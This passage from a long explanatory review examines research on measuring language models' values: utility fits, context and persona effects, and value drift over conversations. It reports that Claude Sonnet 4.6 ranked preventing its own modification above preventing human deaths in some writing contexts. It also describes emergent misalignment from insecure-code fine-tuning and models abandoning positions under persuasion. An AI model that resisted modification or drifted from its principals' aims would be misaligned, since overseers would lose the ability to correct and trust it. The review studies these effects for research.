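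They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, named after L. L. Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. A utility is a number for how strongly the chooser favours an outcome. In Thurstone's version it varies a little from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Whichever outcome draws the higher number wins. The probability that x beats y is therefore

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

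The function Φ turns a gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

Suppose a language model prefers the fall in poverty to the kayak in 18 of 20 answers, and the kayak to $10 in 15 of 20. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the square root of any two variances added together is 1. Only the gaps between outcomes matter, so the $10 can be set at 0. A 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.67, which puts the kayak at 0.67. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.28, which puts the fall in poverty at 1.95. These numbers predict that the model will prefer the fall in poverty to the $10 about 97% of the time, although it hasn't yet been asked to compare them. If it does, three numbers summarise its choices. But if it usually takes the $10, its preferences are circular, and no three numbers can reproduce them.

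In the real fit, the software also estimates the variances. An outcome with a large variance produces mixed answers even when its average is high or low. For example, if the kayak had a variance of 3.5 and the gap were still 1.28, the language model would choose the fall in poverty in only 74% of its answers.

### Coherence, scale and rephrasing

Mazeika and colleagues held back some pairs of outcomes and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted which one the model preferred. The predictions were correct 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time when coin flips replaced the model. Circular preferences were also rare. Mazeika and colleagues put them below 1% for the largest models, although their figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%, compared with roughly a third for coin flips.

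Larger models were more coherent. The accuracy of the fit correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used here to measure capability. More capable models also had utilities that resembled one another's. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe of the model's internal activations recovered the utilities almost as well as the fit to its choices did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

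The basic result has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that fitted utilities and behaviour diverge, but it first repeated the fit on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the seven judging by its name, did about as well as the rest.

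Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when the prompt changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, and relabelled the options as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". They also asked the questions after a long stretch of software work, in which the model had read a bug report and code and written a fix. The utilities were highly correlated across versions in each case. When a model was told to answer as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the correlation was only 0.13, so the measure can detect a large change.

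Option order affected some answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 or $1,000 instead, it made a definite choice. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference and count it as a 50–50 preference, which improved the fit for many models. That is a reasonable reading, but a habit of answering "A" whenever the options are close would produce the same data and the same utilities.

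### The same choices inside a task

Those checks all change the form of the question or what comes before it, but not what the answer is for. Trhlik and colleagues varied the answer's purpose by placing each choice in one of five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, or a neutral version with only the question. They named the task in a line before the options and, in a line after them, told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing A or B. The prompts did not assign the model a persona.

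The five models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices in total. In one experiment they compared 15 countries, two at a time, on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or more beautiful people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures.

For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the winners differed between each pair of contexts. They differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If context had no effect, about three in 60 would be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

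To see whether any change to the setup would have the same effect as context, they reran the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with paraphrased prompts and with different temperatures. Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 3 of 30 cells and temperature in 8 of 150, which is about the rate expected by chance. Context had made a difference in 22 of 60. The 10% for paraphrasing is rough because it comes from only 30 cells, but it is well below the 37% for context.

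Compared with its own average, every model ranked Global South countries higher when writing a vlog script and Global North countries higher when answering the bare question. On matters of taste, the gap between the two groups' average ranks changed by 1.9 places out of 15. An audit that used only bare questions would therefore measure each model near one end of its range.

Some of this variation might be desirable, since a vlogger and a newspaper reporter would write differently about which country has cooler people. But a model's ranking of countries by life expectancy should not depend on the writing task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking did in 6 of 10 pairs of contexts. These factual shifts mostly reordered countries within the North and within the South, and the gap between the two groups moved by only 0.4 places.

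Context also changed how firm a model's preferences were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same country in both orders in about 92% of comparisons in the neutral version, but in 72% for a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues dropped the inconsistent answers before running their main test, so the 37% does not include this loss of preference.

### Why an exchange rate can swing while the ranking stays put

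The second experiment followed Mazeika and colleagues more closely. It used 50 outcomes in six groups: human lives in seven world regions, sums of money, animals, powers for AI systems, world events such as nuclear war, and the model's own shutdown or modification. Trhlik and colleagues asked about every pair 20 times in each context and fitted separate Thurstonian utilities for each one.

The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. Still, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair, though typically by no more than a few places. The ranking of world events was the most stable, while the ranking of human lives was among the least stable.

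One of those small moves changed whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death. It did so for six of the seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

The sizes of the gaps between outcomes changed more than their order did. Trhlik and colleagues measured the gaps with exchange rates. They set the utility of "no change" to 0 in every context, then divided one outcome's utility by the other's, ignoring the sign. The numbers below are an invented example.

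| Outcome | Utility, bare question | Utility, vlog script |
|---|---|---|
| One death averted | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| You receive $1 million | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange rate, life to money | 2 | 4 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the exchange rate has doubled. The rate depends on how far the life and the money each are from "no change", and those distances can shift a good deal without affecting the order.

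For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest rate among the five contexts by the smallest. The median ratio, averaged over the five models, was 2.47.

| Model | Country cells with a significant shift, of 60 | Outcomes that changed rank between some contexts | Median swing in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49 times |
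| Qwen3-30B-MoE | 21 | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68 times |

Mazeika and colleagues use "exchange rate" for something else. They ask about different quantities of a good, such as the lives of 10 or 100 people from one country, and fit a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity. They can then work out how many lives from one country the model would trade for a life from another. This is how they arrived at their best-known figure, that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. (Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences between countries disappeared when it could answer "no preference".)

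A rate of this kind could be even more sensitive to context. Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, equally fast for both countries. If a new context halves the gap in utility between one Japanese and one American life, the rate falls from 10 to its square root, about 3. Trhlik and colleagues did not test these rates.

### How much of the swing is real

The figure of 2.47 probably overstates the effect of context, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if context had no effect. When Trhlik and colleagues compared contexts two at a time, the average swing was a factor of 1.55. Their controls for paraphrasing and temperature covered only the country rankings, so the experiment does not show how far rewording alone would move an exchange rate.

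Dividing by a small number adds to the problem. A trivial gain such as $1 has a utility close to 0, the utility of "no change". If its utility falls from 0.05 to 0.01, every rate with $1 in the denominator grows fivefold, though the model is nearly indifferent to the dollar in both contexts. This may explain why the rate swung by a factor of about 38 or more for one pair of outcomes in twenty.

When a model is decisive, the size of the gap between two outcomes is also hard to measure. In the worked example with the kayak, a gap of 2.5 gives a preference of 99.4%, and a gap of 3.5 gives 99.98%. With 20 answers, both will usually come out as 20 out of 20. The software must then estimate the gap from comparisons with outcomes in between, and the estimate is poor if there are few of those. Exchange rates between outcomes that are far apart may therefore be unreliable even within a single context,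 including the neutral one that Mazeika and colleagues used.

The country results don't have these weaknesses, because they are counts of wins and involve no utilities. They are stronger evidence that context matters, although "better vibes" is a less serious question than the value of a life.

### What the checks did and did not vary

The results of the two experiments differ less than their conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues judged robustness by correlating whole lists of utilities. By a similar measure, values also look robust across the contexts that Trhlik and colleagues tested, with an average correlation of 0.96. But almost any two sensible lists of utilities for outcomes ranging from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's will correlate highly, so the measure can miss changes among outcomes with similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues did not show that trade-offs between these similar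 outcomes were stable, and Trhlik and colleagues found that many were not.

Accurately predicting held-out choices doesn't show a fixed set of values either, because the held-out pairs use the same kind of prompt as the pairs used for the fit. Predictions could be 100% accurate on each of five tasks even if the language model had a different set of values for each one. High accuracy shows that choices within one setting are consistent, which is a real and non-obvious finding, but it doesn't show whether they match the choices made in another setting.

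This also helps explain an apparent contradiction about scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more coherent, while Trhlik and colleagues found that the most capable model they tested was the most sensitive to context and the smallest was the least. A more capable model may choose more consistently within a task and also respond more to differences between tasks. Its answers may also be less noisy, which makes shifts easier to detect.

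Trhlik and colleagues tested only five models, and only in English. GPT-4o, the source of the most striking figures in *Utility Engineering*, was not among them. Trhlik and colleagues also let the models reason before answering, whereas Mazeika and colleagues required a single letter, but they report that the main patterns also appeared without reasoning. In a separate experiment, they had nine models write free text in the same five contexts and scored it for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking changed with the context, but the differences in scores were tiny. So context may affect forced choices more than it affects ordinary prose, at least in tone.

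The experiment also doesn't show why the rankings differ between contexts, as Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge. The model's own priorities might change with the task, or they might stay the same while the model writes what it expects a vlogger to say. Someone who believes the model has a single value system could choose the second explanation and argue that the vlog script hides its real preferences. But it is hard to say which prompt would reveal them. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question also elicits a particular style, with formal and heavily hedged reasoning, and that its rankings were among the furthest from those in the other contexts.

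Results from other settings support the same conclusion. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in research for the Federal Reserve, had models divide money between themselves and another party. Most favoured equal splits, but hiding the social side of the situation led them to keep more. According to an Anthropic report cited by Trhlik and colleagues, the choices its model Claude Mythos Preview made between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how.

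### What is left of the single value system

Models keep the same broad order of preferences whatever they are writing. They prefer saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to a nuclear war. But nobody needs a value prompt for that, and since the utilities of large models converge, we learn little from it about any particular model. Value prompts deal with close calls between two good things, where the evidence for a fixed answer is weakest. Testing the walking company's prompt with bare A-or-B questions might therefore not predict how the assistant will weigh judgement against safety when it writes a trip plan.

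*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) proposes a standard for trust that is more sensible than demanding the same answer everywhere: how a model acts on one set of reasons should help predict how it would act on others. A model could meet this standard even if its trade-offs changed with the task, as long as a developer could foresee the changes. The common lean in vlog scripts suggests that some shifts are predictable, while the reshuffled life expectancies suggest that others have no reason behind them.

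Putting a person's preferences in the prompt does not guarantee a consistent scale either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026) studies systems that give a model a person's own description of what they like and have it make numerical judgements on their behalf. It tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, could produce the averages of those judgements. For example, if the model judges on average that the ridge walk is worth $40 more to Ruth than the valley walk, and the valley walk $30 more than a day at home, then the ridge walk should be worth $70 more than the day at home. The paper concludes, as its title states, that the judgements are not self-consistent.

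## What does giving the model a role do to its values?

Giving a model a role can change its expressed values a lot, even when the description of the role never mentions values. It's less certain that the new values fit the character or that they last. Piet, who asks the walking company's assistant to play a mountain-rescue volunteer, wants it to replace its own priorities with a rescuer's and to still have them when he asks again ten minutes later.

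### How far a role moves a model, and how steadily

Costa and colleagues tested 15 models from six developers. They measured separately how much a model's answers changed from one persona to another and how steady they stayed when it repeated the same persona. Each model answered the 30 moral-foundations questions ten times as each of 100 personas. Most personas have a job or a hobby but no stated moral outlook. One is an iOS developer who hates unnecessary typecasting, and another is a former military nurse with a passion for artisanal cheese.

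Some roles moved the answers by two points or more. With no persona, the models averaged 2.53 out of 5 on loyalty. As a hardcore fan of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, they averaged 4.74. Playing a traditionalist who thinks Christmas belongs only in December raised their scores for respect for authority from 2.55 to 4.58 and for purity from 1.95 to 4.40. Playing a sceptical statistician lowered their scores on all five moral foundations by between 0.9 and 1.2 points. This drop may have little to do with morals, since the scoring doesn't correct for respondents who rate everything low.

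The table lists the robustness (R) and susceptibility (S) of every model. The middle column converts R back to points on the 0-to-5 scale, the same unit as S.

| Model | R | Scatter when the same persona repeats an answer | S, the spread between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
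| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
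| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Models differ about 33-fold in robustness, which is how steady their answers stay within one persona, and the differences largely follow the developer. They differ only 1.6-fold in susceptibility, which is how much their answers change between personas. Even for DeepSeek V3, the least robust model, answers vary more than twice as much between personas as within one.

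The comparison of susceptibility is slightly flawed because the models were not all scored on exactly the same personas. Costa and colleagues dropped a persona from a model's results if the model left any question unanswered in that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most susceptible model, also had the most answers that did not begin with a rating as instructed.

Roles shift some values more than others. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility is 0.55 for fairness, 0.63 for harm and 0.98 for purity. Without a persona, the models already rate fairness and harm above 4 out of 5 on average, so a role that emphasizes these values can raise their scores only a little. A score that starts nearer the middle of the scale has room to move in either direction.

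### How a Claude model can be both steady and easily moved

The Claude models gave by far the steadiest answers within a persona. But in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's country rankings changed with the writing task more often than any other model's.

These results don't conflict, because robustness measures how much an answer changes when the prompt stays the same, and Trhlik and colleagues changed the prompt. Across the 15 models of Costa and colleagues, robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a developer can't predict from a model's robustness how far a role will move it. The two Claude models ranked ninth and tenth for susceptibility.

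Steadiness also makes a shift easier to detect. Suppose one model picks Japan over Peru in 20 of 20 news articles and 14 of 20 vlog scripts, while a second picks Japan in 13 and 7. Both have shifted by six choices. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.02 for the first model and 0.11 for the second, so only the first shift passes the usual 5% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead is measured by the number of significant results, not the size of the shifts, so steadiness may explain some of it. But its exchange rates also swung the most of the five models, so the lead is unlikely to be purely a statistical effect.

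The comparison is limited because it involves different Claude versions and tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also less consistent in the Reddit task than in the neutral one when the order of the two countries changed, so a model that is steady on a moral questionnaire may not be steady in every kind of writing.

Costa and colleagues guess that Claude models are steady because Anthropic trains them partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles. They suggest that this gives the model practice in working out how people with different values would judge a case, so it plays each persona more precisely. The models' middling susceptibility fits this idea and counts against the simpler explanation that they are steady because they ignore personas. But any training that made the models more certain of their ratings would produce the same figures.

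### Does post-training set one quality and pre-training the other?

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness, while pre-training mainly determines susceptibility. The developer accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and larger models from the same developer are no more robust. Susceptibility varies little and has no clear link to the developer. They attribute this to the similar text that all these models were trained on.

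Models from one developer share their post-training, but they probably also share much of their pre-training text and the software that runs them. Sorting models by developer therefore cannot separate these causes, which leaves a gap in the argument.

The evidence that the developer doesn't matter for susceptibility is also weak. The developer accounted for 54% of the variation (p = 0.14). Randomly sorting the 15 models into six groups of the same sizes would account for 36% on average, so 54% is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems. But 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

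The low temperature also explains part of the contrast between 33-fold and 1.6-fold. A temperature of 0.1 raises the odds between two ratings to the tenth power. If a model is twice as likely to answer 4 as 3 at a temperature of 1, the odds at 0.1 become 1,024 to 1, its answers scatter by 0.03 points, and R is 32. If a second model is only 1.2 times as likely to answer 4, the odds become about 6 to 1, the scatter is 0.35, and R is 2.9. The two models differ 11-fold in robustness, though at a temperature of 1 their answers would scatter almost equally, by 0.47 and 0.50 points. Costa and colleagues found that the gaps in robustness between models widened as they lowered the temperature. A modest difference in how strongly training makes a model favour its top answer could therefore produce much of the range in the table.

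To prove the inference, researchers would have to post-train one base model in several ways and measure both qualities each time. They would also have to apply one post-training recipe to base models trained on different text. Researchers have now done parts of this work.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) took four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, and fine-tuned one copy of each on code with security holes and another on secure code. Earlier researchers had found that narrow training on insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. All versions then answered the same questionnaire as the same 100 personas.

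Training on insecure code cut robustness by 66% to 88%. Training on secure code, which contained nothing harmful, still cut it by 60% on average. This supports the first half of the inference, since it shows that training after pre-training can change robustness a great deal. The second half is less well supported, because susceptibility rose by 37% to 112% after training on insecure code, or 70% on average, while the gap between the least and most susceptible of the original 15 models is only 57%.

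The higher susceptibility came from more extreme ratings, not better acting. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% afterwards. Personas whose ratings had differed by a point or two now gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale, which raises susceptibility but makes the characters cruder. A developer who chose a model for its high susceptibility could end up with one that plays caricatures. The effect on susceptibility was much smaller, 4% to 16%, when Costa and Vicente used three other harmful datasets and gentler training settings on two Qwen models.

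In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary post-training rather than fine-tuning on insecure code. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pair made up of a base model and its post-trained version. They gave a model two prompts that differed in one attribute of a persona, such as high or low risk tolerance, and asked it to choose between A and B. The persona effect is the change in the log odds of choosing A. For example, if A is the risky option and a model picks it 60% of the time as a cautious person and 80% as a bold one, the log odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so the effect is 0.98. They measured this effect for 57 attributes.

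Post-training multiplied the average size of these effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair. But log odds exaggerate the change in the answers. Doubling all of a model's log odds has the same effect as halving its temperature, and susceptibility responds only moderately to temperature. The range is therefore weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that pre-training determines susceptibility.

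The pattern of effects that Zhou and colleagues found partly supports Costa and colleagues. Multiplying all of a base model's persona effects by one number accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects after training. Post-training therefore mostly scaled differences that the base model had already learned, but it did not scale them all equally. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task.

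The closest thing to the missing experiment is a comparison of Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which started from the same base model and went through different post-training. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the attribute-by-attribute changes in each model predicted those in the other, and neither prediction was significantly better than the single multiplier. So two post-training recipes could change the persona effects in different ways even when the pre-training was the same. Overall, the evidence suggests that pre-training supplies most of the differences between characters, and that later training sets how strongly and how evenly the model expresses them.

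### Does the role move the model in the right direction?

Neither robustness nor susceptibility measures whether a model told to be a volunteer answers as real volunteers do. Zhou and colleagues compared models' persona answers with American survey data. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas matched people's answers worse. The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so other effects of post-training could explain the worse match. Using human answers to adjust each model's temperature removed almost all of the difference.

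The adjustment couldn't fix the models' more basic errors about how groups of people differ. When two groups differed on a question, the models got the direction of the difference right only 57% to 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95% of the time. These are small models, and a survey of the general public doesn't test how well a model plays a particular job. Still, a model that often misjudges which of two groups favours something more will not reliably capture how a rescue volunteer differs from a hiking blogger.

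Other studies from 2026 used demographic roles and had mixed results. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), an explicit demographic profile brought the answers of five of seven models closer to the group's average values, raising the correlation by 0.03 to 0.27. The study attributes the gain to stereotypes, which may describe a group's average but poorly predict one user's values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared ways of using a person's country. Three of four models predicted a country's survey answers better when the prompt asked for a forecast than when it asked for role-play or described the user. Role-play therefore does not always make the best use of what a model has learned about people.

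A role also affects some questions more than others. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked six models about the same situations in two ways, once as a personal choice and once as a judgement of what is socially appropriate. With a persona, the GPT model's share of "allow" answers rose from 13.6% to 26.4% on personal choices, but only from 9.7% to 10.1% on social norms. That seems right, because a new character may want different things without changing what society expects. Qwen's share instead rose from 3.4% to 11.2% on social norms and changed by only two points on personal choices. For most of the six models, the two kinds of answer agreed less often with a persona than without one.

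The rest of the prompt can also weaken a role. Zhou and colleagues inserted one trait into a full character profile and found that, in base models, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. The cause may be the length of the profile or the position of the trait, and effects this small are sensitive to numerical rounding. Rewording the prompt also changed which attributes mattered most. They tested personas, not value prompts, but a developer who has tested a line on its own would be wise to test it again inside the finished system prompt.

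### Does the role survive a chat?

Kovač and colleagues started this line of research by testing whether a character keeps its values through small talk. They had 21 models from six families play 60 characters from Tolkien and 50 real people, including Nelson Mandela and Joseph Stalin. Each character chatted for three messages about grammar, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or chess, and then answered the PVQ, a values questionnaire. With five random seeds, each model answered 60,000 questions as the Tolkien characters and 50,000 as the real people.

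They scored the models by rank-order stability across the five topics.

| Model | Tolkien characters | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.24 | 0.46 |

These two models did best on the real people. The Llama 2 and Phi models did poorly on both casts. None reached the 0.57 that psychologists measured in children between ages 10 and 12, even though the children had two years to change and only the conversation topic changed for the characters.

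Roles can affect a model's values even when stability is low. When Kovač and colleagues plotted the value profiles from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the heroes clustered on one side and the villains on the other. Some of the reordering may have been among characters with similar values, where it matters less. For example, the score drops if Merry and Pippin swap places on benevolence, though few readers could say which hobbit is more benevolent.

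Storing Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in a compressed 4-bit form lowered its score on the Tolkien characters from 0.43 to 0.30. The Llama 2 chat models were unstable whether the role was in the system prompt or a user message. When the characters had to act, the best stability was 0.68 for how much time to give to religious practice, 0.31 for how many coins to give a beggar and 0.16 for whether to keep a lost bag of gold.

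The models looked much steadier without a persona. On ipsative stability, which measures how consistently a model orders its own ten values, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct reached 0.84 and Qwen-72B 0.73. Every chat or instruction-tuned model was also more stable than its base version. That advantage was less clear when the models played characters, perhaps because post-training teaches a model to be a pleasant assistant and so makes it worse at playing villains.

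All 21 models date from early 2024 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Costa and colleagues tested newer models, but without any conversation before the question. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a persona holds, though it measured features of the models' language and not their values. It calculated how much of the variation in language came from differences between personas rather than between repeated samples of one persona. The share was 0.505 for Qwen3-4B, the most consistent model, and 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, the least consistent. The rest was chance variation between samples.

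Kovač and colleagues tried longer chats only with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Tolkien characters, because each run was so large. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, with most of the loss in the first 35. Ipsative stability stayed high throughout. They then estimated the model's neutral profile by giving it the PVQ 50 times with no persona or chat. As the conversations grew, the characters' value profiles moved closer to this neutral one, so the model still ranked the ten values consistently, but less and less as the character would. If the same thing happened to Piet, he would still be addressing a rescue volunteer after forty messages, but the advice would reflect the assistant's default priorities.

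## Does a value set at the start of a conversation last to the end?

Instructions given at the start of a conversation often weaken as it goes on, and how much depends on both its length and what the user talks about. Liscio and colleagues tested prompted values directly, over ten turns, to compare prompts with steering vectors. Other researchers tracked something close to a prompted value, such as an instruction about format, an opinion, the assistant's default persona, or a position the model took a few messages earlier.

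### Why a prompt might lose its hold

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for drift. The model may give less weight to the system prompt as text accumulates. It may conform to the user. It may also stay consistent with its own earlier replies, so that a small concession in message five makes a larger one in message ten more likely.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether instructions last by having two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. For example, the copy playing the user might be told to be joyful and the one playing the assistant to reply in French. Afterwards, they replaced the user's message in each round with a test question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and had the assistant answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0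 to 1, in this case by the probability that it was in French. The hundred system prompts covered answer formats, languages, facts to remember and the assistant's character, but not values.

In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy followed its own instruction less and less. It also increasingly took on the other copy's instruction, although it saw only that copy's messages. An assistant that talked to a joyful user became more joyful, which is evidence that the model conforms to the other speaker. Du and colleagues' debates are also evidence of conformity, since Llama-3-8B usually gave up its choice after one round of counter-argument.

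To write each word fragment, a language model assigns weights, called attention, to all the earlier fragments, and the weights add up to 1. If it spread them evenly, a system prompt of 50 fragments would receive 25% of the weight in a conversation of 200 fragments and 2.5% in one of 2,000. Li and colleagues measured the prompt's actual share in one attention head (one of the many parallel units that compute these weights) of LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The prompt therefore lost weight faster when the user spoke than when the model did, which the growing length of the conversation alone wouldn't explain.

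Li and colleagues report only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fade together. They then tried to reverse the fading by raising the system prompt's share of the attention weight, π, to a power k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better over 16 turns, but it lost some accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked about as well, and better late in the conversation, but took up space in the context window. Neither result proves that fading attention was the cause, because strengthening an instruction will increase its effect whatever had weakened it.

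The explanation for drift with the least evidence is that models stay consistent with their own earlier replies. In an ordinary conversation, the user's messages and the model's replies accumulate together, so their effects are hard to separate. An experimenter could separate them by rewriting the model's earlier replies and leaving the user's messages unchanged, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

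### Opinions after a debate or a long read

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the same question again. They measured stated belief by having the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a stance. For example, a model that supports veganism might be expected to book a vegan restaurant. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which stance the action reflected.

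In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the persuasion runs, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind. In the reading and research tasks, which had no persuader, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and thinkers, or researched the same topics on the web, and then answered 51 political survey questions.

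The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. Geng and colleagues did not run Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in the debates.

| Model | Stated, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated, after reading | Behaviour, after reading | Stated, after research | Behaviour, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
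| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

A persuader who used facts changed GPT-5's stated belief in 72.7% of cases, and appeals to values, norms, empathy or authority changed it in 61% to 66%. None of these approaches changed Claude Sonnet 4's stated belief in more than 30% of cases. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to its refusals, since a model that keeps refusing a risky request tends to persuade the other side that the request is harmful.

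They also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then settled, but their behaviour kept changing. A developer who checked on an assistant by asking for its priorities might therefore miss later changes in its decisions.

The paper's abstract reports that behaviour and stated belief align, but the main text describes a partial misalignment. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions far more often than its statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the reverse. GPT-5's stated beliefs changed much less after research than after reading (1.7% against 13.5%), but its behaviour changed by about 10% both times. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, behaviour changed in roughly a quarter of cases whichever task came first. This may be because these models choose somewhat different actions on every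 run anyway. Asking twice with no task in between would show how much of the change is noise, but the table's percentages don't subtract such a baseline.

The changes in stated political belief are harder to dismiss as noise because the models' answers became more conservative after conservative texts and more progressive after progressive ones. The conservative shifts were larger, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move.

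Geng and colleagues also replaced up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question with a placeholder. After reading conservative works edited this way, Grok 4 changed its answers about as often as it did with the full text. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific claims, which may be right, though a long conservative book is still plainly conservative without 200 of its sentences.

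These percentages don't measure how easily models abandon values in general. For the debates, Geng and colleagues picked safety requests on which the two models disagreed and looked for moral questions on which models often disagree, so many of the initial answers may have been close calls. Some changes may also have been improvements. No system prompt told the models to hold on to a value, so GPT-5's only reason to keep its first answer was that it had already given it.

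In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that more capable models often shift more, and suggests that they absorb the accumulated text more deeply. GPT-5 shifted more than OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B in debate and after reading. But it shifted less than Claude Sonnet 4 after reading and after research, so capability is at most part of the explanation.

### Does drift level off?

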